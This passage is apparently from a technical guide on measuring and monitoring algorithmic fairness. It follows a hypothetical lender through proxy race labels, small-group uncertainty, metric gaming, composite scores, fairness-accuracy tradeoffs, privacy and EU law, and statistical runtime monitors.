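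The survey was small, with half its respondents in Sweden and nearly half researchers, so the percentages are rough. Later studies have covered related questions but have not repeated the survey. *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports on 188 complete responses from 25 countries. About 11% of respondents said that their projects did not consider non-functional requirements. 34% counted choosing metrics among the most difficult tasks, compared with 67% for managing customers' expectations and 57% for matching requirements to the data.

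Two studies suggest that the problem is partly the low priority given to fairness. Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues surveyed 117 professionals and found that fairness still ranked below other qualities in AI development. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners and found that teams often put deadlines and model performance ahead of fairness. Some practitioners also confused fairness with accuracy. One said that a model for Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%, but a model could be that accurate while making nearly all its mistakes in one group.

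Ready-made tests have not solved the problem. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people whose job was to check whether language-model systems demeaned or misrepresented social groups. All 12 had rejected public tests that did not suit their system, and many had written their own. One had examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias and found that many of its examples merely contained words about gender, which is a failure of content validity. Interviewees also found it hard to know when a score should cause concern. They seldom considered reliability when choosing a test, perhaps because so many tests had already failed on validity.

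### Missing or wrong group labels

To calculate its gap, the lender has to know each applicant's group. American lenders often don't know their applicants' race, so analysts estimate it. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses a person's surname and neighbourhood to calculate the probability that they belong to each racial group.

Wrong labels can hide a gap. Suppose the software puts a random 30% of each group in the other one. The people it labels A are then 70% real members of A and 30% members of B, so their approval rate is 0.7 × 62 + 0.3 × 51 = 58.7%. For those it labels B, the rate is 54.3%. The measured gap is 4.4 points, and the lender appears to meet its limit although the true gap is still 11. With two groups of equal size and a share e of random errors in each,

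measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

Non-random labelling errors can instead exaggerate the gap. Suppose 300 of group B's applicants live in areas where most people belong to B, and the lender approves 45% of them. The other 200 live elsewhere, and the lender approves 60% of them. If the software relies on neighbourhood and labels those 200 as A, the measured approval rates are 45% for B and 61.4% for A, a gap of 16.4 points. These labels are right for 80% of applicants. Labels with the same accuracy but random errors would give a gap of 6.6 points.

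The accuracy of the labels is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the gap. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) cites research that found only a weak relationship between the two. Analysts must also choose how high a probability must be before they assign someone to a group. According to research cited in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), the measured gap is highly sensitive to this arbitrary choice.

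Jacobs and Wallach prefer to let people state their own group. They warn that guessing it can itself cause harm, and that race and gender are also contested constructs. But a lender without self-reported data has to choose between a doubtful estimate and none. If it has accurate labels for even a modest sample of applicants, it can at least find out the direction of the estimate's errors.

### Groups too small to measure

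A lender that treats women fairly on average and group B fairly on average may still treat women in group B badly. Checking every combination of characteristics quickly becomes impractical. Five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 combinations, and ten produce 1,024, which is more than the number of applicants the lender has in a week.

Suppose 12 of this week's applicants are women over 60 in group B, and the lender approves five of them. Their approval rate is 42%, about 15 points below everyone else's. But a standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 15% to 72%, so the data are compatible with both severe discrimination and generous treatment.

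Some common statistical methods, such as the bootstrap, make this worse. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the original data. If a group has four applicants and the lender refuses all of them, every new sample also contains only refusals, so the estimated approval rate is 0% with no uncertainty. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples and proposes a test that adapts to the size of the group.

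*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) bases a metric on that test. If the confidence interval for a group's gap includes zero, the gap counts as zero in the average. This prevents chance differences in dozens of tiny groups from making a fair system look unfair. However, the 15-point gap for the 12 women would also count as zero, while a much smaller gap in a large group could count in full.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) objects that some existing metrics "lower the fairness bar" for smaller groups. It proposes testing whether every group is likely to get a minimum level of performance, instead of whether all groups get the same level. Even with this test, the lender would have too little data on these 12 women to be confident whether they get that minimum. It should report "too few to tell", then collect more data or read the seven refusals individually.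 At 12 applicants a week, it would have 624 after a year and could estimate the approval rate to within about four percentage points, but by then any unfair treatment would have lasted a year.

### When the metric becomes a target

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people use it as a target. They find ways to improve the number that do little for the value it stands for.

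Jacobs and Wallach describe the use of "value-added" models to score teachers in American schools. These models estimate a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test results. Many school districts used the scores to distribute resources and decide which teachers to keep, often with no way to appeal. Schools responded by manipulating their scores, and teachers concentrated on what the tests covered. A teacher who inflates a class's results can also distort the score of next year's teacher, who starts from a false baseline and seems to have made the pupils worse.

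The lender could easily produce the same effect by paying a manager a bonus for keeping the approval gap below five points. The manager could have the agent tell people in group B with interrupted earnings, before they apply, that they are unlikely to succeed. Suppose 120 of the 150 decide not to apply. The lender then approves 210 + 9 = 219 of the remaining 380 applicants, or 57.6%. The gap falls from 11 points to 4.4, so the manager gets the bonus even though 36 fewer people in group B get a loan.

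A second metric, such as the number of loans to each group, would expose this trick, though the manager might find another. It would be safer to have people who don't benefit from the metric calculate it, and to check it occasionally against a measure that nobody has a reason to manipulate, such as interviews with people who abandoned an application.

Tests for language models can lose their value in a similar way, even if nobody intends it. Half of the practitioners Harvey and colleagues interviewed were uncomfortable using public tests, because the questions may already be in a model's training data.

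### Composite scores

Managers who have to compare two systems often ask for a single number. The usual method is to score each value from 0 to 1, multiply each score by a weight and add the results, with weights that sum to 1:

total = w₁ × fairness + w₂ × transparency + w₃ × auditability

| | Fairness | Transparency | Auditability | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
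| System 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| System 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Each system does better than the other on at least one value, so their ranking depends on the weights. System 2 ranks higher with equal weights, but system 1 ranks higher when fairness has a weight of 0.6. If the other two values share the remaining weight equally, the systems tie when fairness has a weight of 0.4.

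Even with equal weights, the result depends on how the lender calculated the scores. Suppose the approval gap is two points in system 1 and eight in system 2. If the fairness score falls steadily from 1 for no gap to 0 for a gap of 20 points, the systems score 0.9 and 0.6, as in the table. If the score instead reaches 0 at a gap of 10 points, which is just as reasonable, they score 0.8 and 0.2. With equal weights, system 1 now wins by 0.57 to 0.50, although neither system has changed.

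Adding scores also assumes that a high score on one value makes up for a low score on another. Tests of structural validity check this kind of assumption. A sum makes sense for demeaning phrases, since ten are worse than five. It is much less clear that fairer approvals make up for a log that doesn't name the approver. If the lender judged each system by its worst score instead, system 2 would rank higher, with 0.6 against 0.4. If the lender treated its five-point limit as a hard constraint, it would have to reject system 2, whatever the total.

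A total can also hide a change in its parts. For example, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell partly because the researchers had rewritten the test. Anyone who publishes a composite score should therefore publish the separate scores, the scales and the weights, and show whether other reasonable choices would change the winner.

### Values without a common scale

Some people object to combining values into a single total, even with carefully chosen weights. They argue that certain values are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit can measure them. It is not obvious, for example, how many clear explanations would make up for one unjust refusal. A total also implies that enough of one value can compensate for a breach of another. But an applicant who has a right to know why a lender refused her keeps that right even if the lender treats other people more fairly.

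One argument for this view starts from a small improvement. Suppose the managers have studied both systems and can't say that either is better. If the two were exactly equal, raising system 1's fairness score from 0.90 to 0.91 would make it better. Yet the managers may still be unable to say that it is. On a single scale, two options must be equal if neither is higher, so the managers' judgements do not fit a single scale. The argument is not conclusive, because there may be a correct ranking that the managers are too uncertain to see.

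The usual reply is that the lender has to install one of the systems, and choosing one ranks it first. Refusing to state any weights only hides that ranking from people who might object to it. It can also waste money. If a lender spends $5,000 to narrow the gap by one point in one branch but refuses to spend $1,000 on an equally valuable point in another, it could get the same improvement for less, and comparing the two prices would have shown this.

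This reply is right that the lender can't avoid choosing and should be able to explain its choice. But one choice doesn't prove that a common scale exists. If the lender picks system 1, it may have given fairness a weight of 0.5 or 0.8, or it may have used no weights and rejected system 2 for exceeding the five-point limit.

The case for incommensurability gives a good reason to protect some claims with hard constraints, and to read totals of 0.63 and 0.60 as the result of the chosen weights, not as evidence that system 2 is better. It does not show that the choice between systems is arbitrary or that the lender may refuse to make it. If the lender publishes the three scores and its reasons for choosing, an applicant who thinks transparency deserved more weight can challenge a specific decision.

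## Where the values conflict, and how large the conflicts are

The size of a conflict between two values matters as much as its existence. A lender might accept ten more defaults a year for a fairer model, but not ten more a day. Researchers have measured the conflict between fairness and accuracy many times but still disagree about its size. They understand how most of the other conflicts arise but have rarely measured them.

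### Fairness and accuracy

Enforcing demographic parity can lower accuracy, as the earlier batch of 200 applicants shows. The model classifies 80% of them correctly and approves 56 people from group A and 38 from group B. Suppose the lender approves 18 more people from group B to reach parity. Only six of the 62 people the model refused in that group would repay, so at least 12 of the 18 would default, and accuracy would fall to 77% at best. Enforcing equal opportunity would not lower accuracy here, because the model already meets it.

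In general, a fairness rule limits which models a lender can use, so if the lender already has the most accurate model possible, the rule can't improve accuracy and may reduce it. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that if even the best model makes some errors, the lender has to trade overall performance against equality between groups. It also proves that no method learning from limited data can guarantee equal performance across groups, even where a perfect model exists, because a method can do badly on a small group while its overall error stays low. This second theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that any particular lender's data will produce a gap.

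Correcting a model for fairness can greatly reduce its accuracy. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one correction tool to models in eight evaluations, including consumer loans, farm loans, healthcare and criminal justice. The tool sets different cut-offs for different groups without changing the model. Accuracy fell by between 1.0 and 15.9 percentage points for nearly the same reduction in the gap between groups. The tool reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below five.

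Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found almost no cost. They studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or places:

- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of jail in Johnson County, Kansas;
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California;
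- support for the 10,000 students most likely to drop out of school in one part of El Salvador;
- help for 1,000 school fundraising projects at risk of failing, which the researchers simulated with public data.

In each case, the researchers measured accuracy as precision, the share of selected cases that needed help. They measured fairness by comparing recall, the share of those in need whom the programme reached, across groups. Recall is the true-positive rate, so equal recall is the criterion known as equal opportunity. With the original models, recall in Kansas was 50% higher for white people, and the disparity among students in El Salvador reached 250%. The researchers then chose a separate cut-off for each group to equalise recall while keeping the total number of places fixed, and tested these cut-offs on later data. Disparities shrank substantially, and precision changed by no more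 than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

Fairness and accuracy sometimes improve together. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied American property taxes using 26 million home sales in 2,844 counties. Counties tax a home according to an official estimate of its value, and these estimates tend to be too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. Suppose the tax is 1%, and a county values a $100,000 home at $130,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000. The first owner pays 1.3% of the home's real value and the second pays 0.9%. Correcting either estimate makes the tax both more accurate and fairer. When the researchers added more information about each property to simulated valuation models, gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time.

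### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as fair. A perfectly accurate property valuation is fair in the sense that everyone pays the same tax rate. But a perfectly accurate lender would fail demographic parity if repayment rates differed between groups. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that criteria like demographic parity tend to reduce accuracy, while criteria that equalise error rates often reduce it little or not at all.

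The size of the conflict also depends on the data. Many assessors use little information about each home, so their estimates bunch around the local average. Better data can correct that, and a county with a poor model can improve both fairness and accuracy until it reaches the Pareto front. A lender that already uses all the available information can only choose among options on the front, where a fairer choice is less accurate. Collecting new data might still move the front.

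The loss of accuracy may also depend on how many people are selected. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that their losses were small partly because each programme could help so few people. Near the top of a ranked list, most people on either side of the cut-off need help, so replacing some members of one group with members of another wastes few places. They expect larger losses where a programme selects more people, or where the data predict outcomes much less accurately for one group. The lender approved 565 of its 1,000 applicants in one week, so it should be cautious about expecting to lose less than one point of accuracy.

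Biased labels can make fairness appear to reduce accuracy when it doesn't. Labels are the recorded outcomes that researchers treat as the truth. Suppose the lender's old records show that 30 of 100 people in group B repaid, but 40 actually did, because staff had wrongly recorded ten late payers as defaulters. If a fairer model correctly approves those ten people, a test against the records counts ten mistakes. *ABCFair* (2024) reports this effect in data on school performance that had both biased and unbiased labels. The researchers trained models on the biased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on the biased labels but more accurate when tested on the unbiased ones. The methods that looked best on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

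A lender could therefore make money by being fairer. In experiments that included two sets of credit data, *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) found cases where a fairness rule raised a firm's expected gains because the firm's training data were biased. But lenders can't assume that every apparent cost of fairness comes from labelling errors. Repayment is easier to record correctly than a teacher's opinion of a pupil, and if group B's higher default rate is real, better labels won't remove the cost of demographic parity.

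Finally, studies use different baselines. Most of Narla's models began with standard settings, whereas the correction tool chose cut-offs to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of good payers and defaulters that a model classifies correctly. Suppose 90 of 100 applicants would repay. Approving everyone gives 90% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy. Approving 70 of the good payers and refusing eight of the ten defaulters raises balanced accuracy to 79% but lowers ordinary accuracy to 78%. Accuracy falls by 12 points without any fairness rule, so some of the accuracy loss that Narla measured comes from the switch to maximising balanced accuracy.

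Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found two problems in earlier comparisons of fairness methods. The methods being compared had started from different underlying models, or had narrowed the gap between groups by different amounts. They ran thousands of evaluations that corrected for both problems. No method they tested beat the simple approach of taking the most accurate model and adjusting its decisions for each group. A lender that wants to know how much accuracy it would lose by being fairer should start from its own best model and measure accuracy at several sizes of gap, using the same fairness goal each time.

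### Fairness and privacy

*System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) points out that measuring fairness requires demographic data, which conflicts with privacy. If the lender collects the data, it holds sensitive information that someone could steal or misuse. If it doesn't, it has to guess which groups people belong to, and wrong guesses can hide a gap between groups.

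A second conflict comes from techniques that protect privacy by adding random noise. The best known is differential privacy. It limits how much one person's record can affect a published result, so that nobody can learn much about that person from it. Formally, adding or removing one record may change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. To publish the number of approvals in a group, the lender can add random noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε. With ε = 1, that is about 1.4 people, whatever the size of the group:

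| Group | Applicants | Typical error in the approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of group B | 500 | 0.3 points |
| Women over 60 in group B | 12 | 12 points |

For the 12 women, the noise is nearly as large as the 15-point gap the lender was trying to check, and it adds to the ordinary uncertainty of a small sample.

Similar noise in a model's training can make the model itself less fair. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, 2023), which summarizes ten interactions between ethical aims, reports that differential privacy usually reduces accuracy slightly, but can reduce it much more for groups with little data. It gives no figures, so the lender would have to compare error rates by group before and after adding the noise. Sanderson adds that specially constructed models can be approximately fair and differentially private at once.

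### Using sensitive data to detect bias under EU law

EU law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The AI Act originally let only the providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that took effect in July, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. If the lender operated in the EU with a model it had bought, the permission would now cover it.

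The permission is an exception and applies only where the processing is strictly necessary. The company must meet six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
- technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the company protects privacy with up-to-date measures such as replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access;
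- no other party receives or accesses the data;
- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

These limits resemble what the EU's data protection bodies had asked for in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, they recommended allowing such processing only when strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and strong safeguards.

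The permission already applies, so that providers can prepare before the duties for high-risk systems begin. But Article 4a doesn't require companies that only use a system to look for bias. The lender could decide that collecting the data is too much trouble and never find out whether it has a gap. The ban on access by other parties may also make outside audits harder, because an auditor who can't see which group each applicant belongs to can't recalculate the gap independently.

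### Transparency, privacy and security

Openness can reveal information about individuals even when a company publishes only totals. Suppose the lender reports that it approved 5 of 12 applicants from one small town. One of them withdraws her data, and the corrected report shows 5 of 11. Anyone who knows that she withdrew can work out that the lender refused her. Rounding the figures or leaving out small groups would protect her but also hide how the lender treats those groups.

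Detailed explanations can also help people cheat. If the lender publishes that 12 months in a job are enough but 11 are not, some applicants with 11 months will claim 12. They may get loans ahead of honest applicants, so too much transparency can reduce fairness as well as security. But secrecy is a weak defence, because people can learn a rule by submitting many slightly different applications. Sanderson suggests giving more detail to more trusted parties. For example, the lender could tell rejected applicants the main reasons they were rejected and show an auditor the full model.

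The size of this conflict depends on what the company reveals, and Sanderson does not quantify it. The lender could estimate it for its own reports by asking a colleague to try to identify people from the published figures and counting how many the colleague gets right.

### Audit records and data minimisation

Data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect and keep no more personal data than it needs, conflicts with auditability because nobody knows in advance which details an investigation will require. A lender that receives 1,000 applications a week and keeps its full records for six months holds about 26,000 files at any time. Keeping them for a year would let an auditor compare refusals with a year's repayments, but a break-in could expose about 52,000 files.

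Article 4a requires a company to delete the sensitive data but keep its reasons for having used them. Once the data are deleted, an auditor can read why the lender needed to know people's ethnic origin but can't repeat the calculation. The lender can partly solve this by storing the number of applicants and approvals in each group. These totals are enough to check the 11-point gap, but not to check whether the lender put people in the right groups or to examine a smaller group that the lender didn't count separately.

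Some records help an auditor a great deal while revealing little about applicants. The approver's name, for example, identifies a member of staff and made it possible to check three of the lender's policies. Copies of bank statements reveal a lot about applicants but help an auditor little, so the lender might keep them only for a random sample of cases.

### Explanation and accuracy

People can follow the steps of a small decision tree, which sorts loan applicants by a few questions. A neural network may predict better, but its decisions are harder to trace. Maalej, Pham and Chazette (2023), in *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI*, use this pair to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and explanation. A lender can measure the difference in accuracy by running both on the same past applications. If the network were right for 80% of applicants and the tree for 78%, a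 lender with 1,000 applications a week would make 20 more wrong decisions each week by choosing the tree.

Property assessment shows how the conflict affects real choices. Studies have repeatedly found that statistical valuation models are more accurate than other methods, but only 16% of assessors' offices used them in a non-representative 2019 survey cited by Smith and colleagues. One in four respondents said the models' results were hard to explain to taxpayers. An even more common reason for not using the models was the belief that existing methods worked just as well, so better explanations alone would probably not persuade most offices to switch.

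A company can also keep the complex model and use a simpler one only to explain it. This doesn't reduce accuracy, but simpler explanations tend to be less faithful to the complex model. Explanations can improve accuracy by exposing a model's mistakes. One engineer interviewed by Boufaied and colleagues said that examining which features influenced a model had improved its accuracy.

### Values that support each other

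Good records make unfairness easier to find. The property tax study was possible because researchers could compare the recorded price of each sale with the official valuation. Without those prices, owners of cheap homes would have had little evidence that they were paying too much tax.

Openness can then create pressure to correct problems found in the records. Gursoy and Kakadiaris say audits require transparency, whether the company opens its system to the public or only to auditors. If the lender also publishes its definition of fairness, applicants and regulators can dispute the definition as well as the result. But these benefits depend on recording the right information. An otherwise complete log that omits applicants' groups would help an auditor find missing approvals but not a gap between groups A and B.

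### How teams settle conflicts

Boufaied and colleagues, whose interview study dates from December 2025, asked 26 practitioners how they balanced fairness against performance, usability and deadlines. The participants had worked on AI projects in 23 countries, mostly in teams of four to 12, and had about four and a half years of experience on average. Their answers fell into three patterns:

| Pattern | Participants | What they did when goals conflicted |
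|---|---|---|
| Fairness as a core value | 4 | Put fairness first and extended the deadline if necessary |
| Fairness as negotiable | 6 | Asked for more time, or delivered on schedule and told the customer or supervisor about unresolved problems |
| Fairness as excluded | 16 | Concentrated on performance, deadlines or usability |

The last two patterns are not clearly distinct, as the study gives two people as examples of both. The results were similar when fairness competed with new features, and one participant called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Sixteen participants put the features first, five gave fairness priority or equal weight, three ignored fairness, and two decided case by case.

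Few of these teams could have known what they would have to give up to make their systems fairer. Only three participants reported using explicit fairness metrics, while 11 relied on general measures such as accuracy and 12 did little or nothing to evaluate fairness. In the programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues studied, fairness improved with almost no loss of accuracy, and some of these teams may have missed similar improvements. But those programmes already had researchers to measure and correct the disparities, and for a small team with a deadline, that work may be the main burden.

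The sample is too small to show how common each pattern is across the industry, though Boufaied and colleagues found no meaningful differences by role, seniority or region. The participants' explanations are perhaps more useful than the counts. Several said they would address fairness if a client asked for it, and a data science manager said it would lose priority unless someone made it an explicit product requirement. A lender that buys its model should therefore put its five-point limit in the contract, along with the metric, the test data and the time set aside for testing.

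## Estimating fairness while a system runs

A contract can require a model to pass a fairness test before release, but the test covers only one fixed set of old applications. Once the system is in use, applications arrive one at a time, and a large gap after 20 decisions may be chance. Applicants can also change. When the large employer in group B's region closed, the lender's gap grew from 4 points to 11, although nobody had altered the model.

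The system's own decisions can further change the pool of applicants. Someone the lender refuses may apply elsewhere, and each new credit check can lower her credit score and make another refusal more likely. Her friends may decide not to apply.

A monitor is a program that tracks a system's decisions and estimates a metric, usually with a confidence interval. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) describes what a monitor can estimate and the assumptions those estimates require.

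### Three quantities and a horizon

Cano and colleagues treat the decisions about one group as a series of coin tosses, in which heads is an approval. The coin's bias, meaning its probability of heads, can change from one toss to the next. The monitor receives the outcomes but not the biases. In the lender's case, the randomness comes from who applies next, since its model always returns the same decision for the same application.

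Let xᵢ be 1 if decision i is an approval and 0 if it is a refusal, and let pᵢ be the probability of approval at that moment. After t decisions, there are three things to estimate:

- outcome fairness, (x₁ + … + xₜ)/t, is the share of applicants the lender actually approved;
- bias fairness, (p₁ + … + pₜ)/t, is the average probability of approval;
- current fairness, pₜ, is the probability of approval now.

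Suppose 1,000 people from group B apply. The first 800 each have a 60% chance of approval, and the 200 who apply after the employer closes each have a 40% chance. If the lender approves 570 of the 1,000, outcome fairness is 57%, bias fairness is 56% and current fairness is 40%. Someone investigating past decisions would want outcome fairness, while next week's applicants would care more about current fairness. To compare two groups, the lender needs a separate coin for each group and takes the difference between their figures.

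The prediction horizon, h, is the number of future decisions that the estimate should include. If φ is one of the three measures and w₁, …, wₜ is everything that has happened so far, the target is

E[φ(w₁, …, wₜ₊ₕ) | w₁, …, wₜ]

If another 1,000 people from group B apply and the chance of approval stays at 40%, the lender can expect to approve 400 of them. Outcome fairness with a horizon of 1,000 is therefore (570 + 400)/2,000, or 48.5%. An infinite horizon gives the long-run average.

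The builder of a monitor must choose the measure, the horizon, the assumptions about how the biases can change, and an acceptable probability of error, δ. The monitor then outputs an interval after every decision. It is pointwise sound if, at any given time, the interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. It is uniformly sound if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true value at its time. Uniform soundness is much harder to achieve, but it matters if the lender wants to check the monitor every day.

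### What is possible without assumptions

Outcome fairness with a horizon of zero is easy. The monitor keeps one number, R, in a register and updates it after each decision:

Rₜ = (xₜ + (t − 1) · Rₜ₋₁) / t

If the lender has approved three of four applicants, R is 0.75. If it refuses the fifth, R becomes (0 + 4 × 0.75)/5 = 0.6. The result is exact even if the biases change, because the lender sees all of its own decisions.

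The long-run share of approvals is impossible to monitor without assumptions. Cano and colleagues prove this with a family of sequences in which a coin lands tails for the first k tosses and heads ever after, where k can be any number, including infinity. Suppose tails is a refusal and heads is an approval. After 10,000 refusals in a row, the lender can't tell whether refusals will continue forever, which would make the long-run share of approvals 0, or every later applicant will get a loan, which would make it 1. The only safe interval is therefore from 0 to 1.

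Nobody expects a lender to behave like this, but the proof shows that every useful claim about the long run depends on an assumption about change. Anyone who publishes such a claim should state the assumption.

### How many decisions it takes

The simplest assumption is that each group's chance of approval stays constant. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a pointwise sound interval. After t decisions about a group, its observed approval rate is within

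ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2t))

of the true probability, except with probability δ. To have 95% confidence in a difference between two groups, the lender can allow each group an error probability of 2.5%. With 100 decisions per group, ε is √(ln 80 / 200), or 0.148. Both rates could be wrong in opposite directions, so the interval around the difference is about ±0.30.

In the earlier batch of 100 applicants per group, the lender approved 56% of group A and 38% of group B. The observed gap is 18 points, but the true gap could be anything from 48 points in A's favour to 12 points in B's favour. If the lender observed the same rates among 1,000 applicants per group, the interval would shrink to about ±9 points, so the true gap would be at least nine points, which is above the five-point limit.

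Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide interval because it holds for every approval rate and sample size. The usual interval for 100 applicants per group is about ±14 points, which would rule out a gap of zero but not a gap of five points. This interval relies on an approximation that is inaccurate for small groups and for rates close to 0% or 100%.

Repeated checking requires wider intervals. Suppose the groups have equal chances and the lender tests each week's new decisions with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The risk of at least one false alarm in a year is then 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If the lender instead tests all the decisions to date every week, the risk grows more slowly because successive tests share most of their data. But Cano and colleagues point out that a pointwise sound monitor that runs forever will still almost surely be wrong at some point.

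For a uniformly sound monitor, they replace Hoeffding's formula with

ε = √(1.1 · (2 ln(π ln t / √6) + ln(2/δ)) / t)

The effect on the lender's interval is large:

| Decisions per group | One check, fixed in advance | Valid at every check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±30 points | ±59 points |
| 1,000 | ±9 points | ±20 points |

Suppose the measured gap stays at 11 points and the lender wants to show that the true gap exceeds five points. With 500 applicants per group each week, a single check after five weeks would be enough. A monitor that the lender can consult after every decision would need about 23 weeks, and 18,000 more people would apply during the additional weeks. One compromise is to fix a few dates for checks and divide the permitted error among them.

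*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) applies the same principle to a yes-or-no test. It limits the probability of a false alarm across all time steps together, so an auditor can check the results after each decision and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) addresses how an auditor can reach a reliable verdict on a deployed model with as few queries as possible. If the auditor can also see the model's scores, they can compare them between groups, but the scores are only a proxy for the decisions.

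### When the chance of approval changes

A constant chance of approval is a poor assumption for a lender whose applicants change. A less restrictive assumption is that the system follows a Markov chain, which moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state. Henzinger and colleagues model a bank as a chain that moves from a start state to a state for the applicant's group and credit score, then to an approval or refusal, and back to the start.

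If the monitor can observe every state, it can count how often each state leads to each of the others and use the counts to estimate the gap between groups. If the credit scores are hidden, the estimate also requires assuming that the bank has been operating long enough to reach a stable pattern, and that someone knows an upper limit on the chain's mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes to settle into that pattern.

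That second assumption makes the interval much wider. For a simple quantity, such as the share of all applications that the bank approves, the pointwise interval in Cano and colleagues' formula is 3√τ times as wide as Hoeffding's, where τ is the limit on the mixing time. If τ is 25 steps, the interval is 15 times as wide, and the monitor needs 225 times as much data for the same precision.

A monitor that ignores the mixing time can report a wrong estimate with high confidence. Cano and colleagues imagine two coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and a process that rarely switches between them. In the long run, heads and tails are equally common, but a monitor that assumed a constant bias would collect hundreds of tosses of the first coin and report that the process strongly favoured heads.

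Henzinger and colleagues describe the opposite error. Suppose a bank chooses between the same two coins at random on its first day and uses the chosen one from then on. The bank is fair on average over both possible choices, but every actual run is severely biased in one direction or the other. They therefore measure the fairness of the current run, which is what its applicants experience. Their monitors took less than a millisecond to update after each observation, so data and assumptions are a more serious obstacle than computing time.

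Some changes result from the decisions themselves. Suppose every refusal lowers group B's chance of approval by 0.02 percentage points. After 1,000 decisions, 500 of them refusals, the chance has fallen from about 55% to about 45%, although the average approval rate is 50%. Cano and colleagues describe a monitor for this case that keeps two registers. One adds up the changes so far, and the other estimates the starting chance from the outcomes, corrected for those changes. Their sum is the current chance. The lender must know the size of each change in advance, and few lenders could say how much one refusal affects later applicants.

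A lender that doesn't want to model the change can use only recent decisions. A one-week window reacts quickly, but it contains only 500 applicants per group, which makes the estimate noisier. The full history is slow to show a sudden change, because after 10,000 decisions about a group, the next one can move its approval rate by at most 0.01 percentage points.

### Tools for live monitoring

According to Narla, the free fairness toolkits AIF360 and Fairlearn give only a snapshot of how a model performs. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify instead recalculates fairness metrics for each scheduled window of live data and sends an alert if a metric's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range.

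Judging each window separately can miss a small but persistent gap. Suppose the lender's true gap is seven points. One week's data can't reliably distinguish seven points from five, so most weeks pass without an alert. Narla proposes a CUSUM (cumulative sum) monitor, which carries small excesses over from one window to the next. The lender exceeds five points by an average of two a week, so its total would reach 12 after six weeks and pass an alarm level of ten. That level again determines how many false alarms the operator gets.

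Stream-based monitoring gives the lender more freedom to define what it measures. In RTLola, a stream-monitoring language, the user describes input streams, such as applications and decisions, and output streams that the monitor calculates from them. The user can also define triggers, which are conditions that raise an alarm. The monitor can use an applicant's ID to connect events that happen months apart, such as a loan and its repayment.

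Baumeister and colleagues used RTLola to estimate approval rates from live data. To prevent false alarms at the start, they added a prior, which works like a number of imaginary earlier decisions. If s of n people in a group have been successful, the estimate is

(s + γκ) / (n + κ)

where γ is the rate expected beforehand and κ is the weight given to it. With γ = 0.5 and κ = 24, a first woman who is refused lowers the estimate for women to 12/25, or 48%, and a first man who is accepted raises the estimate for men to 52%. The measured gap is four points instead of 100.

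In a simulated hiring process with an alarm threshold of ten points, this monitor raised no alarms when men and women had equal chances. When men had a 50% chance and women 20%, it raised alarms continuously from about the 85th time point. Because the prior starts both groups at the same rate, it helps prevent early false alarms for fair systems but delays the alarm for unfair ones.

The settings strongly affected the number of alarms. Baumeister and colleagues simulated 2,000 rounds of university admissions, with 100 applicants in each. With a threshold of ten points, choosing students at random set off 187 times as many alarms as a method designed to equalise acceptance rates when κ was 80, but only about six times as many when κ was 30. At a threshold of 8.5 points and κ = 54, even the equalising method set off 1,031 alarms. These alarms have no guaranteed limit on how often they are false,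 unlike the intervals of Cano and colleagues, so a lender would have to tune the monitor on its own simulated applications.

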